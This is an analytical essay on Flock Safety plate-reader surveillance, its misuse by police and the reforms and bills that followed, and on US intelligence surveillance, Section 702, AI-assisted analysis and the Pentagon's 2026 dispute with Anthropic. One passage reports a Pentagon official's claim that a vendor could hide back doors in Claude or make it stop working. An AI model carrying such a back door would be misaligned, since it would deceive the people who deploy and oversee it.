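Some popular claims go further than the evidence. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said that "Flock is always watching" and that it knows when people go to the doctor. Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026), which includes his statement, also says the cameras record 20 billion vehicles a month. That figure is the number of scans, and the United States has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so the average is about 70 scans per vehicle a month, or a little over two a day.

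This is not continuous tracking, so the claim that Flock follows everyone all the time is inflated. But the average hides large differences. A car in a remote area may never pass a camera, while a commuter may pass several twice a day, enough for a month of records to suggest where the driver lives and works. The doctor example is also realistic. According to an affidavit, a Wisconsin officer used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. The system can reveal such a visit if a camera is nearby and somebody looks.

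The claim that Flock sells data directly to immigration authorities is also unsupported. The ACLU of South Dakota makes a milder claim, that the company was "sharing" local data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In August 2025, however, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that Flock had no contract with any Homeland Security agency but had run limited pilots with two of them, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. He also admitted that some of Flock's earlier public statements had been inaccurate.

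Flock Safety (2026) states that it does not sell customer data. A company that has had to correct itself on this subject deserves less trust than usual, but the known routes to federal agencies are the pilots, the sharing settings and searches by helpful local police. A ban on selling data would leave all of these open. (Federal agencies do buy personal data elsewhere, and EPIC (2026) cites an FBI plan to spend $36 million on nationwide plate reader access.)

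Flock's contracts have added to the suspicion. The default terms include a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" licence, and Fortune reports that Boston police and the Massachusetts ACLU demanded changes to restrict data sharing. Berkeley's police oversight board warned that any company that bought Flock would acquire the city's data without the city's consent.

There is little evidence that Flock's plate readers recognize faces. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a critic of the company, told reporters that Flock lets police search for keywords and people, but he attributed live facial recognition to other city camera networks. Searching for a man in a red jacket is different from learning his name. Still, outsiders can't easily inspect the software, and a vendor could add face recognition later, so a rule against it would make sense even if the readers don't do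 it now.

### A million investigations

Flock's own claims need the same scrutiny. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports the company's claim that over the past year its cameras helped close about a million police investigations and find about 10,000 missing people. The Post reports that Flock said it had "helped support" more than a million investigations, which is a much weaker claim because a single search could count as support.

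The FBI estimates that American police clear roughly 1.5 million violent and property crimes a year. If Flock had helped close a million of those, it would have played a part in about two thirds of the total, though it serves only about 7,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. The company may be counting minor offences and other matters, but nobody can check without a published list.

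It is also unclear how many of these cases police would have solved without the readers. In a randomized trial published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with plate readers did not reduce crime in the places they covered. The trial measured crime rather than solved cases, and it used a few readers on patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about a national network.

The figure of a million remains a sales claim, but good evidence shows that the cameras help in some serious cases. Michigan Public reports that they helped police find the body of the suspect in the December 2025 shooting at Brown University. The mayor of Tempe, Arizona, acknowledged that the cameras had helped his officers even as the city switched them off.

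### From local logs to a national dispute

Residents obtained much of the evidence against Flock. Police search logs are often public records, and a local group in Joplin, Missouri, requested them. It found that officers gave a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs", for 85% of searches and linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. The website Have I Been Flocked combines logs from many places and lets drivers check whether officers have searched for their plates. Bakely used it to learn how often Steffman had looked her up. After the site exposed the Milwaukee officer, his department withdrew most officers' access to Flock, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

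Volunteers for DeFlock, a website run by the Colorado activist Will Freeman, had mapped more than 76,000 license plate readers from various vendors by February 2026 and more than 130,000 by August. Some of that increase probably reflects more volunteers rather than more cameras. The map let residents see which cameras they drove past every day, and local groups could take it to a council meeting.

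A Super Bowl advert in February 2026 brought the subject to a much larger audience. Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, was promoting Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from neighbours' cameras. Many viewers thought the same network could be used to look for people. Within days, Ring and Flock dropped a planned partnership that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for video. The companies said that the work would have taken more time and resources than expected, and that Flock had never received any Ring customer's video.

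The advert was about doorbells and dogs, so it was poor evidence about plate readers. It served more as a signal of what linked cameras could do, and such signals can make a risk seem larger. The partnership ended quickly, but the largest wave of city cancellations came six months later, in the same month as the Post's investigation.

By then politicians in both parties had taken up the issue. On August 26, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into Flock, and Sanders promised a bill against it a few hours later. Rankin (2026), in *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, describes candidates in both parties attacking the cameras, including a Senate candidate in Florida who sold anti-Flock merchandise. Langley had once called the DeFlock movement "terrorists" and apologized for it. He had also blamed the anger more on the current federal administration than on his company,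 according to *Too Little, Too Late*, a critical response to Flock's reforms. He was partly right, because a camera seems more threatening to people who distrust whoever might search its data, but the documented misuse by local officers did not depend on who was president.

### How many places have cancelled?

Published totals range from 30 to 214, mostly because the people counting used different periods and definitions.

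| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | January 2025 to February 2026 | Cities that cancelled Flock contracts | at least 30 |
| ACLU | Year to July 2026 | Localities that ended Flock contracts | more than 55 |
| DeFlock | Up to August 26, 2026 | Cities that moved to cancel or reject Flock | more than 90 |
| Institute for Justice | Up to September 2026 | Jurisdictions that cancelled with any plate reader company | more than 100 |
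| Secure Justice | 2021 to August 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | 214 |

The NPR figure comes from Wilkins, the ACLU's from Curl (2026), in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*, and the law firm's from The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026). The *Flock Termination Tracker* from Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, has the broadest definition. It includes suspensions and contracts that expired without renewal, and it covers sheriffs and institutions as well as cities and counties.

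Of its 214 cases, 165 date from 2026, including 90 from August. That leaves about 75 between January and July, reasonably close to the ACLU's figure for a slightly different period. The gap between Secure Justice's total and DeFlock's is harder to explain. DeFlock's should have been higher because it also counted cities that rejected Flock without ever signing a contract. But DeFlock counted only cities, and it may have missed some of the August cases.

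More places ended their Flock contracts in the autumn. In November, San Diego's council voted unanimously to shut off its cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). DeFlock had mapped more than 550 cameras there, while Santa Cruz had eight, so the number of cancelled contracts is a poor measure of how much the network has shrunk.

Flock told reporters that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, but did not say how many cities it had gained. If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 of Secure Justice's cases, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months. That would be remarkable for a company with 5,000 to 6,000 communities in total, so it may have left out cities that ended a contract early or only suspended it. Langley had also given NPR a ratio of seven to one, but for customers rather than cities.

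In December, Flock cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than it expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The company could still have gained more customers than it lost, but the cuts make the ten-to-one figure less impressive.

Some counties gave reasons other than privacy for leaving Flock. The sheriff of Madison County, Georgia, decided that the costs outweighed the benefits, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). Officials in another county said they had better uses for the money.

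### Which safeguards would have stopped the abuses?

On August 13, nine days after the Post's investigation appeared, Flock announced reforms. It cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven. Officers must enter a case code for every search, and police must also use automatic checks for suspicious searches, which had been optional. Only about a third of Flock's 7,000 police agencies had been using those checks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer whose searches look abnormal loses access until the department reviews them, and agencies have until January 1, 2027, to adopt most of the changes, Fortune reports.

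The shorter retention period would have done little to prevent the known abuses. The ACLU points out that, by Flock's account, roughly 90% of searches happen within a week of the data's collection. A stalker mostly wants to know where somebody is now, and Steffman sometimes texted Bakely minutes after she went somewhere. Agencies can still choose a longer period, and according to Flock's September notice, the new default applies only to new police customers.

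The case code is more useful because it makes lying riskier. An officer can enter the number of a real case, but a reviewer can then check whether the car was connected to that case. Langley had long resisted requiring a case code, but later told the BBC that groups such as the ACLU were right about it. The reform still depends on police reviewing one another. Steffman ran his department, and a Milwaukee internal affairs detective who was investigating another officer's misuse of Flock has been charged with misconduct for allegedly misusing it himself. The Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" and said Norfolk, Virginia, has too few staff to review searches properly.

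Reviewing searches also takes work. In Hall County, Georgia, the sheriff's office flagged 85 of 758 searches, then linked some of them to homicides, stolen cars and other legitimate business. Thirteen states require police to audit plate reader use, and at least eight make misuse a crime. Idaho does not treat such misuse as a separate crime, and its attorney general declined to charge a sheriff who had searched for his wife's car.

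| Safeguard | Officer tracking a former partner | Searches by outside agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the contract | Stops it on the city's cameras, not on those next door | Same |
| Deletion within three minutes | Stops searches of past movements, not hot-list alerts | Same |
| State ban on sharing | No effect within the department | Stops them if the settings comply |
| Seven-day retention | Little effect | Little effect |
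| Case codes and compulsory checks | Deters it if an honest reviewer follows up | Little effect if the other agency approves of the search |
| Ban Flock Act | Stops it only where police give up their readers | Stops federal agencies' own use |

New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data within three minutes unless it matches an active alert. Breached.company prefers this to cancellation because police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but cannot build a history of everyone's movements. The rule would have prevented most of the searches in the stalking cases. It might still allow a search like that of a Florida deputy, who found a young actress by putting her on a watch list. But police also could not search past plate data for a suspect they identify a day after a crime.

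California's ban on sharing addressed the right problem but did not protect Mountain View, because the city relied on a setting that the vendor controlled. The Institute for Justice and others want police to get a warrant before each search. This requirement would address both kinds of abuse, since an officer would have to give a judge a reason for following a particular car. Police object that getting a warrant takes too long in an emergency, but an exception for emergencies could resolve much of that concern.

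The Ban Flock Act, which Sanders, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced on October 2, covers plate readers from every company. It would stop federal agencies from using them, except for toll collection, and would let people sue the federal government over violations, according to TechRadar's *US lawmakers led by Bernie Sanders introduce the Ban Flock Act*. It would also withhold federal funding from state and local governments that use plate readers, but would not directly ban their use. Whether the bill stopped local stalking would depend on how much each town needed the money. Police1's *Bipartisan 'Flock-Off Act' would block federal funding for ALPR systems* describes a similar House bill.

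Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would allow the cameras but limit data retention to ten days, require written approval before a search and forbid facial recognition. The approval rule addresses stalking more directly than anything in the Ban Flock Act. But the bill would also shield driver data from public records requests. If that covered search logs, it could block access to the kind of records that exposed the Milwaukee officer. When the two Senate bills were introduced, it was unclear whether Congress would have time to vote on either before the new session in 2027.

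### Leaving Flock for a rival

Cancelling a contract doesn't always turn the cameras off promptly. Plymouth cancelled its contract after the system wrongly flagged a journalist, but the cameras were still up a month later and the police chief unplugged them (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). Cancelling also doesn't protect residents who drive into the next town. The city of Newburgh, New York, ended its contract in October, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

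Some cities wanted a different supplier rather than fewer cameras. The Mayors Innovation Project's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that Fitchburg, Wisconsin, gave its police 120 days to find a company that offered more control over the data. According to the same report, the mayor stressed that the city was "not against the technology". Denver's replacement contract with Axon has new rules on retention and on sharing data with federal authorities, Axios reports. If Axon follows these rules, Denver will have dealt with the outside searches, which were a large part of the complaint.

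Switching vendors is much less likely to stop officers from misusing the system. At least four of the Post's 50 cases involved Flock's competitors, and a smaller company may attract fewer requests for its logs. Smalley reports that privacy activists had long worried the uproar over Flock would let companies with very similar practices escape attention.

Tempe went further and said it would not look for a replacement. Its monthly audits had found no misuse, but its mayor considered the risk too great. The audits were decent evidence about the conduct of Tempe's own officers, but not about that of other agencies that had searched its data before the city cut off automatic sharing that August. The published counts don't separate cities like Tempe from cities like Denver, so they don't show how far plate reader use has declined.

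## American intelligence data, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the lapse of Section 702

Drivers could check some of their suspicions about Flock because police search logs are often public records. American intelligence agencies keep most of their records secret, so anyone who suspects them of misusing data depends on leaks, court rulings and the agencies' own statistics. The suspicion that the NSA was collecting ordinary Americans' phone records turned out to be true.

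In 2026 many people feared that the government would use AI to monitor Americans through data it already had or could buy. That fear was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In June, Congress let Section 702, one of the country's main surveillance laws, lapse, but AI probably had little to do with the lapse.

### The phone records program

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had a huge database of Americans' phone calls. Two of the phone companies it named denied supplying records, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had done so. From 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence,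 whether the NSA collected any data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly".

Three months later the *Guardian* published a secret court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls each day, including the numbers, times and durations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which mostly works in secret, had accepted that practically everyone's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations. Clapper apologized for his answer, which he called clearly erroneous.

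The documents did not show that the NSA was listening to all those calls. The program collected no conversations, and the press reported in 2014 that it missed most mobile calls. Some early stories about PRISM, the separate program on which Grimes based his model of leaks, said the NSA had direct access to the servers of Google, Facebook and other companies, which the companies denied. A later official review described a narrower arrangement, in which the government names an account and the company must hand over the account's messages.

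NSA analysts searched the phone records for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but they could follow each number's contacts for three steps. If everyone had called 100 different people, one starting number would lead to just over a million others.

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk collection. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those linked to a particular number. The agency could follow contacts for only two steps, or about 10,000 people in the same example. The act also directed the court to hear from independent lawyers in important cases and required the government to publish significant rulings, at least in summary.

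These safeguards closely addressed the documented practice, but getting them took two years and two further pressures. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the bulk program was illegal, and the provision behind it expired on June 1. The program's value was also hard to defend, because in 2014 a federal privacy board had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Under the replacement program, phone companies sent the NSA records it had no right to receive, and the agency shut that program down in 2019.

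### How Section 702 reaches Americans

The 2015 act left Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) largely alone. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. Under it, agencies choose foreigners outside the United States and require American phone and internet companies to hand over their communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court approves the program's rules for up to a year at a time but not each target. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

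Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The main dispute is about searches of these stored messages. An FBI employee can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant, although the FBI would normally need one to get that person's emails from Google.

The Brennan Center, a legal research group that wants a warrant requirement, lists baseless FBI searches for protesters, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to congressional campaigns. The FBI has since cut its searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though they rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet. Lawfare reports that an inspector general and the court found the bureau's compliance improving.

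These figures may be incomplete. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center, said that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. EPIC (2026) says that a recent court ruling, apparently the classified opinion of March 17, 2026, found significant compliance problems. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), Wyden agreed to a short extension of the law in April only after the leaders of the intelligence committee joined him in a letter to the government about the opinion. The order approving the program that month was still unpublished in December, so the public can see the improving statistics but not the latest criticism of them.

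Opponents of a warrant rule argue that the government may read what it already lawfully holds. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a search to getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has held four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. But investigators of most non-tax crimes need a court order to see someone's tax returns, which weakens the comparison. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial judge found that searches for Americans can require a warrant, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as the first such ruling. The case is on appeal.

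### Data that agencies can buy

Agencies can also buy information about Americans from data brokers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Agencies say the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy, and privacy groups call this gap the data broker loophole. The *Chatrie* ruling of June 2026 also concerned data that police had demanded from a company, so it did not settle whether agencies need a warrant to buy data.

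The evidence that intelligence agencies buy Americans' data is good because the agencies have admitted it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data that included Americans, and that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the Americans' data. In 2024 the NSA acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet connections, though not the contents of their messages. The House passed a bill to close the loophole that allows these purchases in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it.

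### What AI changes

Laws on surveillance mostly restrict what the government may collect, and the cost of analysts used to limit how much of it anyone read. Suppose each of the 349,823 targets sends or receives 50 messages a day, or about 17.5 million in total. If an analyst can read 1,000 messages a day, reading them all would take about 17,500 analysts. If the messages average 100 words and a language model costs $1 per million words, the model could read them all for about $1,750 a day.

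AI can also link a purchased location history to an email address and summarize the result in plain language. None of this requires the government to collect anything new, so a law about collection may not apply.

A rule requiring warrants for searches might not fully apply either. The current rules treat a search as targeting an American if the search term is likely to identify a particular American. If an official asked a model to list everyone in the data who seemed to be organizing a protest, the answer could include Americans whom nobody had searched for by name. It is unclear whether the agencies would count the request as a search for any of them.

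Far less is known about how agencies actually use AI on these data.

| Claim | Best evidence | What nobody outside has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and defense agencies use language models | A federal court found that they have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024 | Which data the models read |
| The NSA uses Mythos, a newer Anthropic model | Press reports from April 2026, which the same court cited | For what purpose |
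| The government wants to use AI on purchased data and Section 702 messages | EPIC says so | Whether any agency has done it, and with what rules |
| AI will make abuses of Section 702 worse | Argument from falling costs | Any case so far |

Demand Progress' *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!*, a campaign petition, presents the last claim as certain. The claim is a reasonable forecast, since the capability exists and officials have misused the same data manually, but the petition gives no evidence for it.

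### Anthropic's two limits

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

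In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. A formal supply chain designation followed on March 3.

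The claim that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans with Claude is unsupported, though many people took the dispute as proof of it. The Pentagon had asked for permission to use Claude for everything lawful, and the court's account of the facts describes no plan to monitor Americans. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* comes close to making the claim when it says that the company "refused to contractually authorize" mass domestic surveillance.

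The underlying worry is still sensible, because a promise to obey the law offers little protection from practices that the law does not yet prohibit. Buying the location histories of millions of Americans is apparently lawful, and so is searching messages collected under Section 702 without a warrant. The NSA, with the secret court's approval, also considered its phone records program lawful until an appeals court ruled that it was not.

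Anthropic is an interested party. It markets itself as the cautious AI company, and refusing the Pentagon supported that reputation. However, it told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When it warns that AI makes mass surveillance practical, it also advertises what its product can do, as criti-hype does. Its own staff provided much of the technical evidence in the case, though the government did not rebut it.

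The limits were also weaker than the dispute made them seem. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means to enforce its terms, so the limits would have worked only if officials obeyed them or somebody reported a breach.

### The Pentagon's case

The government's strongest argument is that the elected president and Congress, not Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces operate. If each supplier could add its own restrictions, officers would have to keep track of what each one allowed, possibly in the middle of an operation. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

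Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

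Michael argued on technical grounds that Claude is a "black box" in which Anthropic could hide biases or back doors. The government later gave up the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model already running on military systems. It still argues, more persuasively, that Anthropic trains every new version, the Pentagon will want new versions, and nobody can fully predict how a model will behave. But the same is true of every company that sells such models, so distrust of Anthropic was the only reason left to single it out.

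The Pentagon's conduct also made the alleged danger hard to believe. Hegseth called the company a threat a few days after threatening to declare it essential to national defense. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

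| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the government by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
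| Main reason | The government punished the company for its public criticism | The company's control over Claude is a risk, whatever its motives |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and denied it a fair process. She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so she did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

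The appeals court majority wrote that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as targeting deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and being called a security threat.

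Because of the second ruling, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

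Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. The lawsuits protect a company's right to refuse, but another company can accept. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI said that its contract would rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. If so, the Pentagon could accept such a limit after all, though the public depends on OpenAI and the Pentagon to enforce it.

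Two Democratic senators proposed putting such limits into law. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for launching nuclear weapons or for killing without human authorization. Adam Schiff's proposal also followed the two limits Anthropic had defended. Neither had become law by early December.

A statute would be a better safeguard than a supplier's terms because it would apply to every supplier and a new contract could not remove it. But Slotkin's bill covers the Pentagon, including the NSA, and not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which deal more with people inside the country. Any such law also has to define mass surveillance. If an agency buys a million people's location histories to look for one suspect, its officials may say they are monitoring only the suspect, while critics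 would count everyone whose data the agency bought.

### How Section 702 lapsed

Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2026 deadline was in April. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend it for three years. Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* reports that the bill added reviews of FBI searches for information about Americans, approval by lawyers and criminal penalties for improper searches, but did not require a warrant. Jake Laperruque, a critic of the program, called the bill "empty-calories".

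To win over conservatives, House leaders had combined the bill with a permanent ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Supporters of the ban feared the government would use such a currency to watch what people bought. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had warned that the combination would be "dead on arrival", according to Fox News' *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal*. The Senate rejected it the next day, and Congress passed a short extension that ran until June 12.

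Fear that a Federal Reserve digital currency would be used for surveillance helped sink a bill to extend Section 702. The Federal Reserve had issued no such currency, and in January 2025 Trump had already forbidden federal agencies to create one.

In June Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had no known experience in national security and had helped start mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's opponents, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Most Democrats refused to extend Section 702 while he was Trump's choice. On June 11 the House voted 218 to 198 against another temporary extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) confirms that the law was automatically repealed the next day.

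### Did American intelligence "go dark"?

Supporters of the law had warned for months against letting it lapse. "We cannot allow it to go dark," House Speaker Mike Johnson said, according to ABC News (2026). Fox News' *Congress extends controversial spy law for 45 days* quotes the House majority leader saying the same. In June, Thune warned that the program would go dark just as hundreds of thousands of visitors arrived for the football World Cup, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Democrats Are Shuttering America’s Strongest Counterterrorism Tool*.

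Collection under Section 702 continued after the statute lapsed in June, because the court had approved a new one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until a certification expires. The Brennan Center calculates that this one expires on March 17, 2027, and companies must keep handing over data until then. The government had told Congress in March about the court's approval, so the leaders who warned that collection would stop had reason to know it wouldn't.

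A milder warning would have been accurate. Nextgov/FCW reported in April that companies might question whether they still had to cooperate after a lapse, and a company that went to court could have delayed collection. The danger will also become real in March if Congress has not acted. Even then, the agencies could seek individual court orders and collect communications abroad under other powers, though probably much less efficiently.

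Officials also make large claims about the program's value. Johnson said that two thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefing comes from Section 702, while the government says over 60% of the briefing relies on it. An item in the briefing can draw on several sources, so neither figure measures how much information the president would lose without the program. Nobody can check the claim by the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee that the program has stopped "countless" terrorist plots.

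But Section 702 has a better record than the phone records program. The privacy board that found little benefit in bulk phone records judged Section 702 valuable, and officials say it contributed to the 2022 drone strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri.

Demand Progress and the intelligence director's office described the same increase in FBI searches very differently. Searches rose by 1,895 between 2024 and 2025, or about 34%. Nextgov/FCW put the percentage in its headline, *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Demand Progress called the increase "a whopping 35%" without mentioning that searches had fallen by 94% since 2022. The intelligence director's office wrote that the number had "slightly increased". The increase is small compared with the earlier fall, but "slightly" understates a rise of about a third.

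Demand Progress also calls the renewal a "surveillance expansion" that bipartisan majorities rejected several times. But the House passed a renewal in April, and continuing a law does not by itself expand it. The 2024 renewal better supports the charge of expansion, since Goitein says it greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

### How much did fear of AI matter?

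The order of events does not support a strong connection between the Anthropic dispute and the lapse of Section 702. Some people connected the two because the dispute took place two months before the April vote and got a lot of attention.

| Possible cause | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Some of the arguments for a warrant rule | Why the House passed a bill without one soon after the Anthropic dispute |
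| Distrust of the administration | Weak Democratic support from the start | Why the law lapsed in June and not in April |
| Digital currency ban | The Senate's rejection of the House bill | The House vote in June |
| Pulte's selection | The loss of Democratic votes in June | Why the law needed another extension by then |

In April the House voted for renewal, with the support of Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on its intelligence committee. Over the following six weeks, the number of votes in favour fell from 235 to 198. AI changed little in that time, but a different person was proposed to head the intelligence agencies. This suggests that fear of AI was not decisive, since it should also have affected the April vote. The comparison is imperfect because the April bill also offered conservatives the currency ban, and some of the lost votes may have been theirs.

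The politicians involved also blamed Pulte, and Thune did so publicly. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Himes as saying that giving Pulte access to the Section 702 database would be like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he was less worried about Section 702 than about Pulte's access to information from all 18 intelligence agencies. Himes and Warner both returned to supporting renewal once Pulte was no longer the issue, as one would expect if he had been their main objection.

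Distrust of the administration predated public knowledge of either dispute. In November 2025, Himes predicted that fewer Democrats would support renewal, according to The Record's *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier lift' next time* (2025). Republicans who resented the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign also distrusted the agencies. Support was so thin that a single bad appointment could defeat the bill.

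AI probably made the existing objections more urgent. In April, Nextgov/FCW listed AI as one of several related concerns, along with domestic surveillance and immigration enforcement. The general public may not have noticed much of this. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that intelligence surveillance was probably last a mainstream topic in 2013, when Snowden made his disclosures. Those disclosures frightened some readers away from Wikipedia articles about terrorism, but nobody has measured a similar reaction to the events of 2026.

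### Renewal through the defense bill

Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. They plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes wants to hurry because he believes the next Congress would pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). He expects to chair the House committee in that Congress. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department warned that delay would put lives at risk.

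*As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress on November 12 to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of the defense bill. The groups want a separate debate, a warrant requirement and an end to purchases from data brokers. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

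As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on December 4, still treated the question as open.

A warrant rule would address the best-documented abuse, because an FBI employee would have to give a judge a reason to read a protester's or a donor's messages. It would not protect foreigners who use American services, whose messages could still be collected and searched. Nor would it cover data bought from brokers unless Congress also closed that loophole. To deal with the fear about AI, the rule would have to apply whenever software picks out an American's messages, even if no official typed that person's name.
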